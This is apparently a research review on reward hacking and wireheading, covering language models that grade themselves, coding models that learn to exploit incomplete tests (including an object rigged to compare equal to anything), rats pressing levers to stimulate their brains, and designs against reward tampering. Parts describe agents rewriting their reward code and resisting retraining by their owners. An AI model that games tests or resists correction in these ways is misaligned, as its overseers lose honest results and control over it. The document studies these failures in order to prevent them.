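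This helps explain why a model can improve by training on its own mistakes. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. The same reasoning suggests that a collapse might begin with a tendency to give one particular answer, because that error is the same on every question and would add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when errors are shared or when training keeps returning to the same questions. In their runs, training on true answers still ended ahead, so two training signals that point the same way at each checkpoint don't necessarily lead to the same final result.

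Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable if they used votes from the original model as a fixed answer key. Accuracy was about as good as with constantly updated votes. This differs from what happened when Zhao and colleagues froze their scorer, because a stored answer, even a wrong one, doesn't change with what the model writes, whereas a frozen scorer still scores whatever text the model gives it. The model can therefore fool the scorer, but not the answer key, by appending a solved problem.

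Small training sets were safer too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only 30 problems, the model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at a given problem. All its attempts then earned the same reward, so further training barely changed the model and accuracy stayed high. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead compare detailed confidence profiles and reward an answer only if it has enough support in two rounds of voting. They report that accuracy held up better during continued training, although the reward still comes entirely from the model.

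### What a model learns about a test before it cheats

In 2024, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* that models trained on a series of tasks they could game occasionally went on to rewrite their own reward code. Researchers see such behaviour only after the model has learned it, so Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for earlier signs in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026).

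Beigi and colleagues rewarded language models based on outside tests of the programs the models wrote. The models didn't produce this signal, but they could fake it because the tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that was programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests but less than 10% on a complete set that didn't affect the reward. In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter programming model ended up hacking in about 65% of its attempts.

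During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed the model the same set of finished programs. They asked whether each program solved its task, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests might explain that. Two other language models graded the replies. The abilities appeared in this order:

| What the model did | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judged whether programs were correct | 27 |
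| Predicted what the tests would accept | 47 |
| Explained how to exploit the gap | 103 |
| Hacked in at least 25% of its own attempts | 164 |

These replies helped to predict later cheating where current behaviour alone would have misled an overseer. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for versions that already hacked 15–30% of the time but did poorly on the questions.

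More training on the faulty reward made the model's programs worse but its descriptions of its hacks more accurate. At step 40, it described 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. At step 200, it described only 14% that way, and for 74% it acknowledged that the program failed the task. The early replies look like self-deception, but they may have been honest mistakes. Beigi and colleagues didn't test whether the model called the hacks correct because they earned reward, which would distinguish the two.

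Beigi and colleagues then took a model that hacked 40% of the time and rewarded it for passing the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model's answers about how to exploit the faulty tests hardly changed. When they brought back the faulty reward, hacking reached 25% again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They see this as a sign that the knowledge had survived, but there may also be a simpler reason. A model that still hacks 3% of the time gives training many more hacks to strengthen than one that has hardly ever hacked, so it should reach 25% sooner regardless of what it can say about loopholes.

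Experiments on the model's internal activity provide more direct evidence that the knowledge matters. Beigi and colleagues identified patterns of activity that accompanied good answers to their three questions. Removing these patterns cut hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected programming accuracy in a setting without tests (61% before, 59% after). But it also made partly correct programs that passed the faulty tests less common and ordinary failures more common, so it didn't simply make the model honest.

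### Learning to inflate a grade without wanting it

A model may know how a test works and exploit it without wanting to pass. The objection that reward is not the optimization target applies to all these experiments, because training can make a model give itself full marks out of habit. Similarly, a model can learn to answer every question with the same number without having any concept of a vote.

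One could test whether Africa and Ting's trained models have more than a habit of giving high grades by telling them that low grades are now rewarded. A model that wanted reward, and understood and believed the message, should switch to low grades at once. A model with only a habit would keep giving high grades until further training changed it. Africa and Ting didn't try this. Beigi and colleagues did change the reward during training, and found that hacking shifted to whichever loophole was still rewarded. But they didn't tell the model about the change, and the shift took many updates, so gradual strengthening of habits would explain it equally well.

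Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Africa and Ting don't claim to know how larger models would behave. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do it more subtly. A model that could infer that people use its grades to decide whether to deploy it might even inflate them to get deployed when they have no effect on its reward. Separating grades from rewards would not remove that incentive.

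## Why do people and animals not satisfy themselves to death?

A brain computes the reward it learns from, much as a language model does when it grades its own summaries. Animals can normally raise that reward only by eating, drinking, mating and so on, but in the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that electrically stimulated their brains. Some rats kept pressing it until they were exhausted. Vazquez Nuñez thinks people also game their own reward signals all the time, and that the puzzle is why they don't do it until it kills them.

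### A pedal wired to the brain

According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he pressed a button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in the brain of a rat in an open enclosure, and noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, then let rats press a lever to stimulate themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for another half-hour, and the researchers compared how much of each period the rats spent pressing.

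Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that a rat pressed an unconnected pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal sent current to an electrode in a rewarding part of the brain, the rat pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the most effective site up to 7,000 times an hour. Rats also learned to run a maze for the current. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. To get from one pedal to another, they crossed a grid that shocked their feet more painfully than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would bear for food.

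Whether a rat ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went on at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed 1,000 times a day, whether it had one hour or the whole day to do it.

Olds used these results to argue against the theory that reward is always a fall in some drive, the idea behind homeostatic reward. At one site, stimulation made a rat eat almost 50% more, as if it were hungrier, yet the rat pressed over 1,000 times an hour for the stimulation. Olds allowed that the current might have reduced some other drive. But the limit on how much relief an animal can get holds only if its reward comes from changes in its needs, and at the hypothalamic sites the current seems to have produced reward directly.

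Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat 20 days of access to a lever that stimulated its brain. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in all, and the researchers saw no sign that it would have stopped. A rat can't live for 20 days without water, so this one must have taken breaks to drink. In this way it resembles the mortal robot that tapes its gauge but still charges its battery.

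*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) reports that hungry rats chose to press a lever for electrical brain stimulation rather than one for food. In experiments of this kind, the rats could get food only for a limited time each day, so time spent pressing for stimulation left less time to eat, and some starved. Thirsty rats preferred a strong current to water but chose water over a weak one.

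*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the belief that the reward from brain stimulation outweighs the need to eat. Rats in the study received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within three weeks and then gained weight again. But they got the current whatever they did, so they never had to give up a meal for it. The result suggests that the current itself doesn't starve a rat, but it doesn't show what a rat will give up to get it.

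### Sweet water against cocaine

Most of Olds's rats had no other reward to press for in the box. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats could try each lever twice before choosing. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the sweet water.

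The rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst doesn't explain why they chose saccharin over cocaine. The dose wasn't too small either, because they still chose saccharin when Lenoir and colleagues raised it sixfold, to half the level that causes convulsions. Another 11 rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day for three weeks, and their intake more than tripled. When they could then choose between cocaine and saccharin, none of them ended up preferring cocaine.

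Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by requiring more presses for the sweet water. The rats became indifferent only when the sweet water took about eight times as many presses as the cocaine. Looking back over five years of such experiments, the researchers found that fewer than 15% of even the heaviest past users kept choosing cocaine. Those few did so even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar.

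Cantin and colleagues also tested rats with one reward at a time, raising the number of lever presses required until the rats gave up. The rats worked up to twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water, although most of the same rats chose the sweet water when offered both. This is partly because cocaine makes rats more active, so they press more. With a ten-minute pause after each reward, they worked about equally hard for the two. A test with a single lever can therefore make an animal seem much more hooked on a drug than it is.

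The taste of saccharin is itself a false signal of calories, so the rats' preference for it doesn't show that they see through false rewards. They liked real sugar as much, so saccharin's lack of calories neither attracted nor deterred them. In these experiments, most rats avoided one false reward because they preferred another, less harmful one.

### What evolution could and could not prepare for

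The obvious explanation is natural selection. Animals that could satisfy themselves to death with whatever was around them left few descendants, so the survivors have preferences that are hard to satisfy falsely in that environment. This also explains why the protection fails against rewards that their ancestors never encountered, such as stimulation from an electrode in a rat's brain. Lenoir and colleagues suspect that sweetness overwhelms rats and people because their taste receptors evolved where sugar was scarce. Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, makes a similar point about goods that companies engineer to exploit dopamine, a chemical messenger the brain uses to learn from reward.

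Vazquez Nuñez doubted that evolved preferences are enough, and a commenter replied that only the deepest ones are fixed. The commenter was thinking of hierarchical active inference, where the generative model has several layers. The deep layers change slowly and act more like preferences, while the layers near the senses change quickly and act more like beliefs. In a follow-up, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, Vazquez Nuñez writes that she was wrong to claim that active inference has no tools for updating preferences, since a hierarchical agent can update those in the lower layers.

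But the correction doesn't explain the starving rats. Hunger is presumably among a rat's deepest preferences, and hungry rats still pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation when food was available. A false signal can therefore override a fixed preference, even if it doesn't satisfy that preference.

### Wanting the real thing

Another commenter on her first post agreed that people often game their own rewards, but thought that when they don't, it is because they care about doing "the real thing". Vazquez Nuñez asked what that could mean for an agent that can access only its internal states. The commenter answered that people want their internal measures, though noisy, to stay close to the external states they represent, and want this for its own sake.

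This preference is coherent. The battery robot that wants a full battery, and knows what tape does, leaves the gauge alone in the same way. But her question exposes a weakness. The accuracy of people's measures is another external state that they have to judge from signals, so a fake they don't recognise will satisfy this preference along with the others.

Recognising that a reward is fake does not always help people resist it. Doctors published a case in 1986 of a patient who could stimulate her own brain at home. She spent whole days doing it, neglected her family and her hygiene, and got an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current. She presumably knew that a device was producing the feeling. She may well have cared about her family and her health throughout, but if so, other preferences outweighed her preference for the real thing. Rats mostly avoid cocaine if they have sweet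 water, but probably not because they care whether a reward is real.

### Preferences that disagree

Vazquez Nuñez proposes that people's preferences protect them by conflicting with one another. In her story about Alice, for example, Alice worries about a friend's opinion and so applies to the university she had been avoiding. An agent of this kind has several candidate sets of preferences and some degree of confidence in each. Vazquez Nuñez argues that if the agent can't be sure its favourite set is a good guide to staying alive, it can hedge by acting on the others as well.

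*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives two rules by which such an agent might act. It could draw one preference at random for each action, with the odds set by its confidence in each preference, or it could combine the preferences, weighting them by that confidence. Vazquez Nuñez hasn't yet modeled either rule formally, and the difference between them matters a great deal.

Suppose an agent has two imperfect internal measures of how well it is doing, and it can either work honestly or use one of two hacks. Each hack falsely maximizes one measure but leaves the other low, while honest work scores fairly well on both.

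| Action | First measure | Second measure | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Hack B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Honest work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Let w be the weight on the first measure. An agent that combines the two gives hack A a score of

w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.9w

This is below 0.7 when w is less than two thirds. Hack B scores 1 − 0.9w, which is below 0.7 when w is more than one third. So when w is between one third and two thirds, the agent works honestly, even though it would have cheated under either measure alone.

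An agent that switches between preferences by picking one of two measures at random for each action never works honestly. If it picks the first, hack A scores 1 and honest work scores 0.7, so it chooses hack A. If it picks the second, it chooses hack B.

This weakens the claim that irrationality protects people. In the example, the rule that works produces a consistent agent with a single two-part score, and the inconsistent rule fails. A commenter asked Vazquez Nuñez whether an agent with two goals would have to combine them into one utility function anyway, and here combining them is what protects the agent.

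Drawing preferences at random does have one advantage, which bears on her question about death. Without hack B, nothing fools the second measure. If the agent has 80% confidence in the first measure and combines the two, hack A scores 0.82 and honest work scores 0.7, so the agent always cheats. An agent that draws at random cheats about four times in five and otherwise works honestly, which may be enough for an animal. A rat that presses a lever most of the day survives if it sometimes acts on its thirst instead, so a rule like this could explain how creatures constantly game their rewards and stay alive. This works only if the agent has at least one preference that nothing in reach can fool.

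### When the preferences fight for control

In her follow-up, Vazquez Nuñez treats preferences as competing sub-agents and gives the example of Bob, who wants to be a good family member and a good vegan. The two preferences usually don't conflict, since being vegan matters more when he shops for food and family matters more when he visits home. But they do at Christmas, when his family cooks him chicken. Whichever preference loses, Bob feels guilty until he makes up for it, perhaps by giving money to an animal charity.

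She thinks the confidence an agent gives to each preference depends partly on the situation in this way, so some preferences are more *salient* than others at a given moment. That is plausible, but it weakens the protection, because combining preferences helps only while the neglected one has enough weight to affect the decision. If the first measure has a weight of 0.9 because the situation brings it to mind, hack A scores 0.91 and the agent cheats.

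Guilt may restore the balance by giving the losing preference more weight later. But guilt is also an internal signal, so a person can reduce it without fixing its cause. In a footnote, Vazquez Nuñez mentions that Bob could resolve the conflict by deciding that his family are a disappointment anyway. This would reduce his guilt without helping his family.

If the preferences really behave like agents, they might also strike a bargain. In the example with two hacks, suppose each measure gets to choose half the time. Both then average 0.55, because each gets 1 on its own turns and 0.1 on the other's. Honest work would give both of them 0.7. Suppose they agree to it, and a single breach ends the agreement for good. The measure whose turn it is can take 1 now and 0.55 per period afterwards, or keep to 0.7. With a discount factor γ, keeping the agreement is better if

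0.7 ≥ (1 − γ) + 0.55γ

or γ is at least two thirds. So even an agent that acts on one preference at a time could work honestly, provided that its preferences are patient and each can tell when the other has broken the deal. Nobody has shown that preferences in a human mind do anything like this.

A person's competing sub-agents may also differ in patience. A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives the example of someone who wakes up with a hangover. The sub-agent that wants to be productive has a reason to prevent future drinking, while the one that wants to have fun cares too little about the future to resist. In theory the patient sub-agent should eventually win, but the person would then have only one preference and lose the hedge that competing preferences provide. The commenter notes that many people keep drinking, perhaps because friends and advertising keep reviving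 the wish or because partying has become part of their identity. If that is why the conflict lasts, it doesn't last because it protects people.

### Many goals that can fail together

Similar ideas came up in a debate in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about "proxy failure", which occurs when an agent pursues an approximation of a target so hard that it misses the target. The article that started the debate, by John and colleagues, gives the example of the brain's decision-making, which pursues an approximation of evolutionary fitness and goes wrong with drugs and overeating. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) reply that the central defence is to have many different goals.

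They point out that the hypothalamus contains separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and that people add a huge variety of learned goals. The striatum, another part of the brain, acts as a kind of "parliament" that decides among these goals. Each goal pursued alone is a poor approximation of fitness, but a balance of goals is a better one. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal, which corresponds to a weight near 1 in the two-measure example.

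Sacco likewise argues that living bodies satisfy many criteria at once rather than maximise a single quantity such as pleasure. He proposes that economic policy reward health and wellbeing directly. But a policy can reward only what somebody measures, and a wellbeing score would still be a proxy for wellbeing.

How a body combines its needs may matter as much as how many it has. An agent could add up the weighted squares of how far each measure falls short of 1, rather than average the two measures, and try to keep the total low. Keramati and Gutkin combine bodily needs by summing squares in this way. Honest work leaves a total of 0.09 whatever the weights. Hack A leaves 0.81(1 − w), because all of its shortfall is on the second measure. Honest work is now better for any w between one ninth and eight ninths, a much wider range than before. Squaring makes large shortfalls count for more, so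 the agent can give one need much more weight and still attend to another that is badly neglected.

No weighting helps against a hack that scores 1 on both measures. The agent that combines the measures prefers the hack to honest work, and the agent that draws one measure at random can't do better with anything else. Diverse measures therefore help only to the extent that what fools one doesn't fool the others.

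Kurth-Nelson and colleagues come close to saying this when they stress that the members of a diverse system need periods apart. Groups solve problems better, they report, if people work alone first and then combine their solutions, while too much communication makes their ideas alike. They make a similar point about sexual reproduction, which reshuffles genes each generation, so a gene has to work well with many others, not just one. These are analogies, and their commentary contains no experiment on whether an animal with more goals is harder to trap.

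Extra measures help prevent self-deception only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose an agent knows 100 tricks, each with a 10% chance of fooling any given measure. Suppose also that it squares the shortfalls and has a few equally weighted measures, so a trick has to fool all of them to work. With one measure, the agent almost certainly knows a trick that works. With two independent measures, the chance is 63%, and with three it is about 10%. If all three share a flaw, so that any trick that fools one fools the others, the second and third add nothing. Even independent measures eventually fail if the agent keeps learning, since an agent with 10,000 tricks almost certainly knows some that fool all three.

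Olds's experiments on rats suggest that the brain's goals are partly independent. He compared how hunger and male hormones affected pressing in 16 rats. At sites where hunger made a rat press more, the hormones made it press less, and vice versa. An electrode at such a site probably imitates one kind of reward, so other needs can still compete with it. In the posterior hypothalamus, however, the sites for different drives are so close together that a slightly stronger current can reach another one, and rates of 5,000 presses an hour were common there. The rates may have been so high because a strong current imitated several rewards at once, although Olds didn't test this.

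The brain also has to choose between the actions these circuits promote, and it may do so by comparing them on something like a common scale. Sacco describes dopamine as giving a single number for the expected net benefit of an action. If feeding, drinking and mating all compete through that number, their errors are independent only until the brain compares them. A drug that raises the number directly makes it wrong for every goal at once, however many the animal has.

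## Can a goal be tied to the world instead of the signal?

A drug can distort all of an animal's goals at once because they compete through one internal number. A machine's designer can choose what such a number depends on. The active-inference robot that preferred a full battery to a "full" reading did not tamper with its gauge. This suggests tying the goal to the battery, which is difficult because the robot learns about the battery only through the gauge.

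### Drawing the routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues compare designs using *causal influence diagrams*, which show how an agent's choices can affect its score. A square represents a decision, a circle an uncertain fact and a diamond the thing the agent maximises. A solid arrow means one item can influence the item it points to.

For the battery robot, the square is its action. Arrows lead from the square to two circles, the battery's charge and the condition of the gauge (taped or untaped). Both circles have arrows to a third, the reading, and an arrow leads from the reading to the diamond, the reward. The robot can therefore influence its reward by two routes:

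action → battery → reading → reward

action → gauge → reading → reward

An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a route from its action to its reward. The robot's reward depends on the gauge reading, so the robot may have a reason to tape the gauge. If the reward depended directly on the battery instead, taping the gauge would change the reading but not the reward.

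A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence. If the reward program gave a reward of 1 whatever the reading, the diagram could look the same, yet the robot would have no reason to use the tape.

The robot also uses the reading to choose its next action, which the diagram shows as a dotted arrow from the reading to a second square. The gauge can therefore affect the reward even when the reward depends on the battery. But it does so only through the robot's choice of action, so the robot benefits from influencing the reading only if that makes the reading more informative. A robot with this goal may therefore want an accurate gauge.

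### Judging the future by present values

The battery's charge can't set the reward directly, because a program has to compute the reward from the information it has. But when the robot considers a plan, it can predict what will happen to the battery and score that prediction. A robot that understands what tape does predicts that taping the gauge will leave the battery full only 10% of the time, and it scores the plan on that prediction, regardless of what the gauge will show afterwards.

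The same approach works for plans that change the scoring. Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward program to return 1 whatever happens. An agent that maximizes the total reward it will receive should do this. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code, and proposed that it judge simulated futures by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function.

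The website Reducing Suffering describes the difference as whether the agent evaluates an action before or after taking it. Its example is a machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were perfectly happy. You would be content once inside, but you refuse to enter because you can foresee that your family would lose your help. The author calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AIs may refute it.

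The robot must also predict how it will behave after its reward program has changed. Suppose it now values a full battery at 1, and the rewritten program would make it stop charging. With a discount factor of 0.9, always charging is worth 8. Rewriting the program is worth only 1 if the robot accounts for the change in its behaviour. If it plans as though it would keep charging, rewriting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.3, because under that assumption it would lose only the period spent rewriting.

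Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent *TI-considering* and the second *TI-ignoring*. TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning here that the agent's later choices may contradict its earlier plans because its reward function has changed. The TI-considering robot protects its goal from accidents, but it also has a reason to stop its owner from giving it a different job. The TI-ignoring robot has no such reason, but it also has little reason to guard its goal against accidents. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a 2016 paper by Everitt and others found that an agent that ignores the effects of modifying itself may modify itself out of indifference.

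Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The mistake is corrected when the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| How the agent scores plans | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both valuable, then collects both |
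| By its present reward function, TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent does what its designers intended, though it may waste effort. For example, it could push rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them after the correction. Some ordinary learning algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. Q-learning values an action as if the best action will follow it, so it may be naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, so some versions may be naturally TI-considering.

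These conclusions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the robot might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The approach also doesn't help if the agent's present values are wrong. A robot that already values "full" readings will correctly predict that taping produces them, and will approve the plan based on its present values.

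### Applying present values to learning

Trained agents may tamper out of habit rather than by plan, so a method that only checks plans could miss it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method, MCVL, that checks the experiences an agent learns from. MCVL looks for experiences in which the reward differs from what the agent expected. It then trains two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without, and predicts how each would behave. It scores both predictions using the agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a lower score.

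In one task, the agent should move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. An ordinary agent learns to collect the bonus repeatedly, which moves the box the wrong way. An agent using MCVL avoided this in every run if it had first practised for at least 300 steps in a version without the bonus. Without practice, it did no better than the ordinary agent, because it had not learned values that would lead it to reject the bonus.

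In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL agents eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, with each result averaged over ten runs. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they fixed the agent's model of the reward after practice and then trained the agent on that model without checking its experiences. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection came from learning what deserved reward before cheating was possible. But in one task, the agent's true performance collapsed without the check. A shortcut in that task brought a punishment only if a supervisor was present, although the designers wanted the agent to always avoid it.

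If the agent's estimate of the true return is never wrong by more than ε, then accepting an experience under MCVL provably lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it. But nothing ensures that ε is small. If the agent had already learned from practice to value the wrong thing, such as hitting targets in a boat race, MCVL would accept the hack.

The timing of the check also matters. Comparing the agent before and after each single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because the agent's behaviour changed only once its value estimates had begun to favour the hack, and the check used those same estimates. An agent can use its present values to reject a bad change only if it evaluates the change before those values have been altered by it.

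### Paying for beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. He compares this to how he thinks about his dogs when he can't see them. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he would avoid a delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

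In one of his two mathematical examples, a bit in the environment gets a new random value every four steps and stays the same in between. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. It can watch the bit, or use a delusion box that sets its observation to whatever it likes. If it watches, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and must guess the fourth, so on average it earns

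(3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

With the box always on, it earns 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

Both of Hibbard's examples reward the agent for guessing a variable correctly, so information is useful to it by design. But if the battery robot charges in every period whatever its gauge reads, it doesn't need the gauge and has no reason to keep tape off it. Hibbard notes a similar limit in deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model doesn't need to keep observing.

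Everitt and colleagues analyse this proposal with a diagram in which the reward depends on the *belief state*, the agent's internal summary of what it has observed and done. The belief state depends on the agent's predictive model, so the agent could tamper with that model too. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in a full battery as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first and the reward function stayed the same, the robot would start working towards an empty battery.

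The agent can take such changes into account or ignore them, as with changes to the reward function. A TI-considering agent may want to preserve its predictive model, which could make it resist further training. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will keep using its present model, so it has no reason to influence later versions. It also gains nothing by planning to make itself believe that the battery is full, because its present model predicts that the battery will be flat.

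The reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a designer gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever it thinks the battery is at least 75% likely to be full. After charging, the robot is 80% confident that the battery is full. A working gauge then raises its confidence to 99% or lowers it to 17%, so its average reward is 0.77. If the robot has taped the gauge and knows it, it learns nothing from the reading, so its confidence stays at 80% and its reward is always 1. This robot therefore tapes its gauge to avoid finding out when charging has failed, although all its beliefs are correct. If the reward were instead the probability itself, the robot would average 0.8 with or without the tape.

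Other misreadings could be much harder to find. In a neural network, the designers may not know which numbers represent the battery, and the agent could look for belief states that the reward function wrongly counts as success. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with no reason to alter its model at least keeps a stable relation between the world and its beliefs. In principle, people could then learn to interpret those beliefs, but the paper doesn't give a method.

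A reward function could also depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a designer can write a reward function that rewards only following that policy, and so never rewards tampering. But a designer who can do this could simply program the policy. A useful reward function would have to identify success in histories that its designer hadn't foreseen.

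### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's proposal requires someone to describe the goal in terms that will match something in the model the agent learns. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent's model to contain both John Smith and his health. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter try to avoid writing the goal out by letting the agent learn it from reward.

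In their set-up, a judge sees the true state s and gives an inner reward u\*(s), where u\* is a utility function unknown to the agent. The agent receives

r = d(u\*(s))

where d is the self-delusion function. With an honest sensor, d changes nothing. The agent uses r as evidence about u\* and tries to reach states that u\* values.

Tying a goal to the world isn't enough to stop wireheading, because an agent can manufacture its evidence. In one chess example, the agent can keep the game level or lose it, and it is unsure which of two utility functions the judge has.

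| Possible utility function | Probability | Level game | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses while its sensor is stuck on 1. Only u₂ gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain that the judge wanted it to lose and values the result at 1. It values a level game at 0, so it loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that losing was right. More generally, Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind values each action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

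They add a *consistency constraint* that compares two of the agent's predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given what the agent now believes about u\*. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. In the lost game with the stuck sensor, the agent is certain to receive 1, but the probability that losing is really worth 1 is only a third. The constraint therefore forbids this action.

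For any permitted action, the agent's expected belief about u\* after the reward is the same as its belief before. To see why, take its belief in one candidate u after receiving r:

C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

The agent averages this over possible rewards, giving each the weight B(r | s). If B and C agree, the weight cancels the denominator. The probabilities C(r | s, u) add up to 1 over all rewards, so only C(u) remains. The value of an action becomes

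V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

summed over states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent keeps the game level. It can still learn from the reward it actually gets, just as Alice could learn from applying to the university although she couldn't expect the answer to raise her confidence on average.

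The constraint permits some faulty sensors. In a level game, for example, both utility functions give 0, so an action that leaves the sensor stuck on 0 satisfies the constraint. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't tamper with its sensor unless it has something to gain. They also tested a small simulated agent that could choose among 20 states, some with an accurate sensor and some with a faulty one. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor stuck on the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the new agent to states with an accurate sensor.

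The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and how to ensure this reliably is an open question. In the simulation, the researchers used two states where they already knew the sensor was accurate. The constraint also doesn't rule out the utility function "whatever the sensor reports", which is essentially Cohen's proximal model and fits every reward the agent could ever see. An agent that considers this function likely enough will value tampering for its own sake.

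Everitt and colleagues extend the approach to other evidence from users, such as corrections. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user as early as it can to learn what to collect. This incentive to get better information about its task is usually good, but it might also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. The designer must specify how the evidence depends on the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and can't learn the connection. A mistake in that specification could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

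Alternatively, the agent could pursue the goal the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless policy. It can't manipulate the user in a history that never happened. But it has to work out what the user would have done in that history, and it may ignore a correction the user made only because of the agent's actual behavior.

### Keeping the meter out of reach

One could also put the gauge where the robot can't touch it, which removes the arrow from the robot's action to the gauge. Having an outside grader score a language model does the same if the model can't influence the grader. Metoyer's penalty for using the reset button left the arrow in place and only made pressing the button less attractive. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process can work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

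Giving the reward program its own gauge can even make tampering less disruptive to the robot, because the robot can tape that gauge and keep an accurate one for itself. A separate gauge is therefore safer only if the robot can't reach it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes separation in time, where the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action can't affect that reward. But tampering such as tape left on a gauge can also raise later rewards, which matter to an agent that plans ahead. The paper accepts that timing can't prevent all tampering, because the agent may tamper through a channel the designer didn't expect. It argues that when many actions are available, an agent can reliably avoid tampering only if its goal doesn't depend on consequences.

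*Decoupled feedback* separates what an agent does from what people judge. Suppose the robot picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks its owner to grade the other. If it tapes the gauge and this changes the owner's grade to 1, training strengthens the action the robot asked about, which may well be charging. Taping therefore gets no special advantage. This protection fails if the robot can raise the owner's grades for taping without raising those for other actions.

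### A model built from the same signals

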